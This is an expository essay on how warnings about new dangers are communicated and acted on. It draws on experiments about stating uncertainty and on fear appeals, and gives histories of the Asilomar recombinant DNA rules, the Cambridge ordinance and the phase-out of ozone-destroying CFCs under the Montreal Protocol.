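Many scientists and journalists fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers left in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only an estimate, such as 2,226 tigers. Others also saw a range (1,945 to 2,491) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

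On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the writers of the report was almost the same with the range as without it, and slightly lower with the hedge.

Pooled results from four experiments were similar. Ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.03, while verbal hedges lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. In a further test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust.

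The verbal hedge may have done worse partly because it didn't indicate the size of the error. If so, readers were right to trust the number less. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the unemployment range hardly changed how uncertain the figure seemed, perhaps because readers did not know what would count as wide. Adding the word "estimated" did not make figures seem uncertain. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in any of the experiments.

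All these numbers described the past or present, whereas warnings are about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) also tested projections, in a series of experiments that began with 10,519 people in several countries. Ranges around COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source, and the results were similar for projections and current figures. Vague statements of uncertainty again tended to lower trust more than ranges did. But a short-term projection rests on much more data than an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

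### Metaphors and the feeling of understanding

Metaphors can make a danger seem more pressing without necessarily helping people understand it. In a 2017 experiment, people who read about climate change described as a "war" felt more urgency and were more willing to change their behaviour than those who read about it as a "race" or an "issue".

A 2025 experiment tested this with 510 British adults. Each read a Wikipedia-style text of about 220 words on the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints or greenwashing (misleading claims to be environmentally friendly). One version extended the metaphor in the topic's name, for example by comparing the atmosphere to a garden greenhouse. Another mixed unrelated metaphors, such as a blanket and an orchestra, and a third used none.

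Readers of the text with a single metaphor rated their understanding highest, at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.18 for mixed metaphors and 5.02 for plain language. When they had to fill in five missing words, though, they got 3.08 right on average, while readers of the plain text got 3.30. That difference could be due to chance, but the metaphor did not improve their scores. The participants already knew a good deal about the environment, so people new to a subject might learn more from metaphors.

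A warning could have less effect on people who overestimate their knowledge of the subject. Earlier research found that people who thought they knew a lot about climate change saw less risk in it than people who actually knew a lot.

### From personal choices to institutions

About 80 percent of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín collected were about health, and about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, but those about the environment or society had almost none (0.06). The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only 11 comparisons. Still, of these results, it is the most relevant to warnings about technology, and it gives little reason to expect that fear alone will make people act.

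One likely reason is that individuals can do little about such dangers. Unlike a smoker, who can quit, a householder worried about a reactor cannot redesign it. But members of the public can refuse to buy a product, protest against it or vote against it. If Witte's model applies here, a frightening message about a technology may push people towards rejecting it, because that is the one response they feel able to carry out.

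Governments, regulators and companies decide on most safeguards against catastrophe, and the fear appeal experiments do not measure how these institutions respond. For a regulator, efficacy would mean having a working safeguard and the legal power and budget to impose it. Even then, officials may hold back to avoid blame, as Maor argues, however frightened they are.

Public alarm can prompt an institution to act, but on only part of the problem. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed in 1984, when Americans were intensely worried about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure. Its staff knew that people were also breathing in significant amounts of the chemical from leaded petrol, but the public heard only about food and water.

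## Why did the recombinant DNA warning lead to safety rules and not a ban?

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 could also offer a workable safeguard. Laboratories could contain the altered bacteria, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, could require them to. The biologists wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had a strong motive to find a safe way to continue. But their agreement didn't end the argument, and in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments for six months.

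### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, described the plan at a summer course that June. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer-causing gene could spread among people and telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him she would not continue with the project. Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed the experiment that autumn.

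Berg then arranged a first meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in January 1973 to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the experts there found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and several million people had received it without any visible change in cancer rates, although nobody had yet followed them up thoroughly.

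Combining DNA soon became much easier. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made it possible to splice DNA from different sources, and someone in the audience said, "Now we can combine any DNA." On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. They also voted to make the request public. The conference's co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted the letter, and the journal *Science* printed it in September.

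The academy put Berg in charge, and he met a handful of colleagues for one day in April 1974. In a report released in July, they asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Berg's group asked scientists only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

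The moratorium was narrow, and scientists could expect it to end within a year. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the committee kept its list of halted experiments short partly so that others would accept it. Everyone observed the halt, although nobody could enforce it and some scientists disagreed with it.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

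The second Asilomar meeting opened on 24 February 1975 with about 150 scientists from 13 countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until it ended. On the second day James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a moratorium, demanded an end to the moratorium. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, then asked whether anyone in the room believed the work carried no hazard.

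Brenner also promoted the idea that made a compromise possible, which was to breed strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to containing them with cabinets and filters. Some participants stayed up that night and had a design for a safer carrier virus on paper by morning.

On the third evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone, and said the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. As Fredrickson tells it, the talk frightened the scientists into uniting, and the organisers worked through the night on a draft. In the morning the meeting voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's motion: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the full statement, among them Watson and two other prominent biologists, Joshua Lederberg and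 Stanley Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support a text he had not seen.

The vote may overstate the agreement. Grace reports that one working group disagreed with the recommendations and that the organisers declined to publish its view at length. Cohen and Boyer later described an atmosphere so unpleasant that some people were afraid to vote as they wished. Still, the day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

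### How the containment levels worked

The central principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Since the estimates were little better than guesses, the rules would start strict and change as evidence came in. In June 1976, the NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines, which its *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines combined physical barriers (P1 to P4) with biological ones (EK1 to EK3 for work with *E. coli*).

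| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Trained staff, limited access and equipment to catch airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, in a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | K12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the gut |
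| EK2 | A weakened system whose inserted DNA survives outside special laboratory conditions at most once in 100 million |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Berg's postponed experiment shows how the classification worked. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), scientists putting DNA from an animal virus into *E. coli* needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system existed yet, so they had to use one of the few P4 laboratories. After copying the DNA and showing that it contained no harmful genes, they could move to P3 with EK2. The experiment that had started the alarm was therefore allowed again, though it was expensive. The guidelines would have prohibited it if the virus had belonged to a more dangerous class of tumour viruses.

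Scientists could also qualify for less strict containment by purifying the DNA they used. A random mixture of bird DNA required P3 and EK2 because it might contain unknown harmful genes. If they used a single fragment that was 99 percent pure and free of harmful genes, the requirement could drop one level on either scale.

If a worker accidentally swallows 1,000 bacteria that just meet the EK2 standard, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving with its foreign DNA, the chance that any of them does so is about 1 in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, and if all of it spilled, about 10,000 could survive. Good laboratories were therefore still necessary even with weakened bacteria, and the guidelines banned batches of more than 10 litres if the altered DNA was known to make a harmful product. They also banned deliberately releasing altered organisms into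 the environment and working with genes for very powerful toxins or DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms.

Containment also let scientists find out whether the danger was real, which a permanent ban would have prevented. At first they seemed stuck, because they could not measure the risk without doing the experiments they feared. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes the solution as a two-step strategy of first creating a contained space and then using it to study the hazard.

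The guidelines were not law. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they at first bound only researchers funded by NIH, and other federal agencies then agreed to apply them to the work they funded. Private companies were free to ignore them, but Grace found that companies followed them more rigorously than most universities did. The companies had more money for safety and good reason to fear lawsuits. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

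### The fight over a Harvard laboratory

The scientists at Asilomar had hoped to keep the debate among themselves, but it reached the public in several university towns. In Cambridge, Harvard University planned to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory with $500,000 from the NIH. Some Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected, and a local newspaper ran the story under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university over its tax privileges, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. By coincidence, the NIH released its guidelines the same day.

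After a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because each side would only try to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because they disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find experts who had not already taken a side.

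Sullivan instead appointed residents, including a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that Wald and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

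Vellucci still wanted a complete ban, but his amendment failed on 7 February, and he then joined the rest of the council in voting for the board's proposals (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to test their altered organisms for antibiotic resistance and to check whether bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. Each university safety committee had to include a member of the community, and a new city committee could inspect the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance also banned any work that needed stricter containment than P3 and EK2, so Berg's original experiment would have been illegal in Cambridge.

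Leber (2025) argues in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* that the historians who recorded the dispute made it look more revolutionary than it was. The ordinance mostly followed the NIH guidelines, and Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 experiments because the NIH had loosened its rules by the time the rooms were ready. In 1983, at the opening of the city's first biotechnology company, Vellucci said he had no worries about such research as long as it paid taxes.

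The case is useful evidence about backlash, even if historians have exaggerated its importance. Residents with no stake in the research spent months on the details and neither panicked nor simply deferred to Harvard. They had an option between approval and prohibition because the NIH had already written safety guidelines. Without those guidelines, the council would have had to write its own safety rules or choose between Vellucci's ban and trusting the university.

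Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978 but could not agree on any. By then many biologists, including some who had raised the alarm, were arguing that new evidence made a law unnecessary. Berg says interest in banning the research faded because people began to see commercial possibilities in it.

### Testing the danger

In 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K12. They concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make the strain cause epidemics. Bacteria that cause disease in the gut need a set of abilities, such as attaching to the gut wall and competing with the microbes already there, and K12 had lost several of them over decades in laboratories.

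Researchers at the NIH then tested a scenario close to the one Pollack feared. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents and infects mice so easily that even a small amount would be detectable. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Some forms of the combined DNA could cause infection when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The results, published in 1979, suggested that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria made it much less dangerous.

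The polyoma tests covered one virus in one species of bacterium, so they could not rule out every accident. But they measured the hazard directly, which a clean safety record does not, and their results suggested that it was small. By about 1978, laboratories had also carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm to people or the environment.

The plan from the start was to relax the rules. The NIH began to do so substantially at the end of 1978, and by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on the research. One of the main safeguards, the use of weakened bacteria, would have worked less well than expected if the danger had been real, because the bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

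### Was the alarm a mistake?

Watson soon came to think so. Some of the reassuring evidence was already available in 1975, so his case doesn't rest on hindsight alone. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments indicating that K12 was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked the members of one working group what experience they had with bacteria that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had little. If the organisers had invited more experts in infectious disease, the conference might have reached the Falmouth conclusion two years earlier.

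Grace agrees that the dangers proved "close to non-existent" but leaves open whether the scientists should have known. Many of them thought a disaster was unlikely at the time but wanted precautions anyway. Scientists still disagree about whether the fear was reasonable given the evidence in 1975. Grace found no sign that a disaster was narrowly avoided, and no strong argument that should have convinced everyone at the time that the research was safe.

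The moratorium may have been easier to justify than the rules that followed. It delayed a limited set of experiments for seven months, a small burden while nobody could rule out an epidemic. The guidelines were a greater burden, since researchers had to build special laboratories or wait for access to them, and the main restrictions stayed in place for more than a year after Falmouth. Nobody seems to have totaled the expense and delay, but Watson's objection is more persuasive against the rules in force in 1978 than against the 1974 moratorium.

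The rules also had a benefit that did not depend on whether the original fear was justified. Many biochemists had moved into the field with little training in handling microbes. They kept viruses on open tables and moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. Asilomar forced them to learn safer methods, and Berg and the geneticist George Church regard this as one of its most important results. Their judgment rests on experience rather than infection rates, but it is plausible because the old habits would also have exposed workers to ordinary germs.

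It is much less certain that the process would have coped with a serious danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would prevent half the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if it destroyed civilisation they would only delay the end by about a month. In that case, only a halt or containment that almost never fails would help. Grace doubts that the scientists would have given up a large part of their field without strong evidence. They wanted to continue their own work, and several admitted that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not.

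### What the organisers left out

The organisers of the 1975 meeting excluded two subjects that worried many people, the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, believe the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right, since containment levels could settle a dispute about escaping bacteria but not one about whether parents should choose their children's genes. But the exclusions also meant that the rules dealt almost entirely with accidents. Church told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was "overblown and under blown at the same time", because people ignored the possibility that someone would deliberately misuse the technique.

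The public had little say either. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter asking to extend the moratorium until more people could take part in the decision, but the participants did not formally discuss it. Commercial interests were also off the agenda, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Yi reports that Berg already knew about the patent effort.

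Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, argued in 2025 that this kind of self-rule by scientists led to later distrust. Berg believed the opposite, that scientists earned trust by openly raising doubts about their own work. The events in Cambridge partly support both views. The conference failed to reassure the city, which suggests that people resented or doubted a decision made without them. Yet residents endorsed nearly the same rules once they had examined them. It is harder to establish whether Asilomar also contributed to distrust decades later, because later disputes, including the one over crops made with the same technique, had many other causes.

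A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 was meant to avoid the earlier omissions. About 300 people attended, including ethicists, lawyers and security experts as well as biologists, and the agenda covered biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms. With so many subjects and interests, groups of participants wrote separate appeals that others could choose to support, rather than a single set of rules like that of 1975.

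One of the most urgent subjects at the anniversary meeting was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things, which nobody can make yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape both the immune system and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Many attendees agreed, but the meeting did not adopt a general moratorium or settle which earlier steps, such as making large mirror-image molecules, scientists should also avoid.

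The 1975 method would be hard to repeat for mirror life. Guttinger points out that the two-step strategy works only if scientists can study the hazard without causing the harm they fear. The strategy fails for editing human embryos because the full effects would appear only after the embryos had grown into adults. Scientists can study mirror-image molecules safely, but they would have to build a whole mirror bacterium to learn how it behaves, and a single escape might be irreversible.

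## Why were ozone-destroying chemicals phased out?

Two chemists warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in June 1974, a few weeks before Paul Berg's committee asked biologists to pause their experiments. The biologists could stop the work themselves, but the chemists had no power over the large industry that made and used CFCs. Governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty. From 1974 to 1978 American shoppers, companies and regulators gave up CFC sprays, which were easy to replace. Action then stalled until 1985, when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then DuPont, the largest producer, also had reasons to prefer a worldwide limit.

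### How a stable gas destroys ozone

CFCs were popular because they hardly react with anything. Researchers at General Motors developed them in the 1920s as a refrigerant that would not poison people, and companies later used them in spray cans and foam insulation and to clean electronics.

The same stability makes them dangerous. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, then worked out what would happen to them:

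1. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, which contains most of the Earth's ozone, because nothing lower down breaks them apart.
2. Intense ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to start again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

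Chlorine is a catalyst in this cycle, so it comes out unchanged, and one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. CFCs also last for decades, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them. Waiting for visible harm before acting would therefore lead to many more years of damage.

### The end of the CFC spray can, 1974 to 1978

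At a press conference, Molina and Rowland warned that losing even 10 percent of the ozone layer could cause as many as 80,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. But their first request was narrow, like Berg's short list of halted experiments. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and ban of CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays, such as hairspray, deodorant and insecticide. They did not yet ask for a ban in refrigerators and air conditioners. Anyone worried about skin cancer could act on the request by buying a different deodorant.

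Few scientists publicly supported the warning, and the spray industry attacked it. Manufacturers questioned the science in full-page newspaper advertisements, and a trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. DuPont asked for two or three years to settle the uncertainties and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it stressed the economic cost of regulation, estimating that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

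Companies that sold sprays began giving up CFCs before the federal government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and other large firms followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required labels on them. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential uses in 1978, almost every American company had switched. Canada and Sweden also passed bans, but most of Europe went on using CFC sprays.

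Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs, so DuPont's executives concluded that activists had distorted public opinion and that policy had followed it instead of the facts. But the ban was reasonable even without much proof, because it cost so little. The alternatives for most sprays were cheaper, and in Mexico the industry itself led the switch. Under Learned Hand's rule, a precaution with almost no burden is justified even when the probability of harm is low.

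### Why progress stalled, 1979 to 1985

The remaining uses were harder to replace. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes for refrigeration and other uses, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its rules beyond sprays and eventually banning CFCs. It relied on a National Academy of Sciences report that predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone. Producers and users formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) say in *There's Money in the Air* that the group was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest once the sprays were gone.

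The scientific case also seemed to weaken in the early 1980s, when new academy reports put the likely ozone loss at only 2 to 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

Some of this was a fair response to new evidence, since a drop of three-quarters or more in the expected damage is a good reason to reconsider a ban. But people were using more CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam. By the mid-1980s this growth had more than made up for the fall in sprays, and producers expected it to continue indefinitely. The spray ban had removed the use the public could see, which probably made it easier to overlook the rest.

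During the lull, in March 1985, governments agreed on the Vienna Convention. It committed them to cooperate on ozone research and provided a framework for later rules, but it did not limit any chemical and mentioned CFCs only in an annex.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been dropping sharply every spring. In 1981 British, Japanese and other research stations had already recorded ozone levels about 20 percent below normal, but none of them published those results at the time or checked with the others. Japanese scientists reported the loss in 1984 without recognising its importance. The researchers most involved in ozone policy expected a slow worldwide decline, so they were not paying close attention to Antarctica.

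The discovery revived the campaign against CFCs. Seventy-nine European and American environmental groups called in 1986 for a complete phase-out within ten years. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

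When DuPont reviewed its position in June 1986, two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran standard atmospheric models with growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level. In September 1986, after the Alliance had changed its position, DuPont announced that it would support an international limit.

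On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by the end of the century and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. DuPont accepted the treaty but still said existing emissions posed no immediate danger. Six months later it announced it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### What scientists knew when governments signed

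When countries signed the treaty, scientists knew that CFCs reached the stratosphere and released chlorine there, and that chlorine could destroy ozone. They also knew that the Antarctic hole was real, but they had not established that CFCs had caused it. Some researchers suspected natural changes in air movements or in the sun's activity, and none of the usual models had predicted such a large or sudden loss. Farman had confidently blamed CFCs in 1985. Andersen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the treaty, say he went beyond the evidence.

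Ground measurements in 1986 had suggested that chlorine was responsible, and research aircraft were flying into the hole in the month of the signing. They found high levels of chlorine monoxide in the air that was losing ozone. Extreme cold over Antarctica produces clouds whose particles turn inactive chlorine into reactive forms, which begin destroying ozone when sunlight returns in spring. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, confirmed the link between chlorine and the hole. It also reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter.

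People disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later maintained that negotiators relied on forecasts of gradual worldwide ozone loss and set the hole aside because nobody could explain it yet. Both accounts can be right, because negotiators could leave the hole out of their calculations while the publicity about it made failure much more embarrassing. It is harder to tell whether they would have agreed on a 50 percent cut without the hole, since the Vienna Convention had already prepared the way for some kind of limit.

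Governments took costly action on a warning before they could interpret its most alarming evidence. This was precaution in the sense that the Rio Declaration set out five years later. The decision looks easy now because the chlorine theory turned out to be right.

### Did DuPont change sides for the money?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the phase-out was also good business for DuPont. When Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and had too many factories. Competition then kept inflation-adjusted prices from rising for more than a decade. European companies, meanwhile, continued to sell CFCs for sprays.

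CFC substitutes were difficult to make, so only a few large companies could compete, and DuPont expected to sell them for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. (An expert team convened by the EPA in 1987 estimated that they would cost 3 to 5 times as much to produce.) No customer would pay that much while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. It also wanted a treaty rather than a purely American law, which would probably have been stricter and would have let its European rivals keep selling CFCs.

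Customers could afford the higher price of substitutes because they used so little of the gas. Suppose a refrigerator contains 200 grams of a CFC that costs $1.75 a kilogram. The gas costs 35 cents, and a substitute at ten times the price would add just over $3 to the refrigerator's cost. The larger worry was that existing equipment might become useless if CFC supplies ended too soon.

DuPont gave a different account. One of its managers testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision, and Heckert said the company had acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. The timing partly supports this account, because DuPont announced its exit within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report, and McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had in effect made its choice in 1986 and that the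 report only made it act sooner. A manager at the British producer ICI also did not see the announcement as a major change.

Commercial interest does not fully explain the phase-out, however. Around 1980, the main CFCs were not very profitable and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it abandoned its research on them and fought the EPA's proposals. By 1986, its managers expected strict regulation whatever they did. The profit motive explains why DuPont then helped to shape the treaty instead of fighting it, but that motive existed only because the warning had made regulation likely. Without that pressure, the company would probably have gone on selling CFCs.

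DuPont also overestimated its gains. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a new solvent. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the former uses had moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main fluorine-based replacement. The rest had switched to entirely different technology, reduced leaks or disappeared. So the remedies were more varied, and often cheaper, than the producers had expected.

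### A bargain for the United States

Governments had their own reasons to sign. The Reagan administration was divided in 1987, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly favoured hats and sunglasses over regulation. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then concluded that the benefits of limiting CFCs would far exceed the costs, despite the uncertainty.

The EPA estimated at the time that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). By the same estimates, the country would have gained about $1.4 trillion for the same cost by acting alone, so it had reason to phase out the chemicals even if other countries did not.

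Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the total depends heavily on how one values lives in the distant future and on how fast CFC use would otherwise have grown. But even if there had been only a 1 percent chance that the EPA was right about the danger, the expected benefit would have been about $36 billion, still more than the cost. Negotiators could therefore see that the treaty was worth its cost without knowing what had caused the hole.

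Sunstein contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which prominent estimates showed would cost the United States far more than it gained. He argues that the United States supported one treaty and rejected the other mainly because of the costs and benefits it expected for itself. His explanation fits both cases well, but official estimates don't settle political disputes on their own. The EPA had already wanted to restrict CFCs in 1980, but failed.

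### A weak treaty that governments could tighten

The 1987 limits would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer, but the treaty's design allowed governments to start with a modest agreement and strengthen it as the evidence improved. They can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds all members without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

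| Year | Agreement | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | The main CFCs and halons |
| 1990 | London Amendment | Other CFCs and two solvents |
| 1992 | Copenhagen Amendment | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early CFC substitute, and the fumigant methyl bromide |
| 1997 | Montreal Amendment | Trade measures for methyl bromide |
| 1999 | Beijing Amendment | Limits on producing HCFCs, and one more chemical |
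| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | HFCs |

In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, set up panels of experts to advise on these decisions. The panels covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and published their findings without political editing. Tolba welcomed industry and military engineers to the technology panel, especially those from organisations that had promised to stop using the chemicals. These engineers knew which substitutes worked and had a reason to find more. A panel of companies trying to keep CFCs might have reported that no substitutes were available.

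Andersen and colleagues regard the panels as central to the treaty's success. They may overrate institutions they helped to run, but the order of events supports their view. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a full phase-out by 2000, after both the science and the prospects for substitutes had improved. The United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995, partly at DuPont's urging. But the panels did not exist when countries signed the treaty in 1987, so they cannot explain that decision.

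The London agreement also addressed the objections of poorer countries. Industrialised countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, and developing countries saw no reason to pay for a problem they had not caused. But their own use was rising quickly and could have undone the cuts elsewhere. Richer countries therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to substitutes. They also promised to help poorer countries get the technology, but refused to make companies license it.

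The fund's effect is hard to isolate because the treaty also used trade restrictions to pressure countries that stayed out. Many of the factories using CFCs in developing countries also belonged to multinational companies or exported to markets where buyers no longer wanted CFC products. Mexico was the first country to ratify the treaty, before the fund existed. Still, poorer countries had made money a condition of their support. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

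### A hole in a shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar offers a cultural explanation in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). Most people know little about atmospheric chemistry and have little reason to learn it, but they already knew from films and video games what happens when a shield fails and deadly rays get through. Ungar calls such familiar images "bridging metaphors". People could picture the ozone layer as a shield with a hole that led to skin cancer, a disease anyone could imagine getting at the beach. Ungar thinks this created a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate danger in everyday life.

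Ungar thought climate change had no equivalent image. The word "greenhouse" suggests warmth and growing plants, the harm seemed distant, and a hot day may not look different from ordinary weather.

The word "hole" was a simplification, since the ozone over Antarctica becomes much thinner but does not vanish. NASA's coloured satellite maps made it look like a real gap. Maxwell and Briscoe agree that this picture drew attention that a "decreasing trend" could not have drawn.

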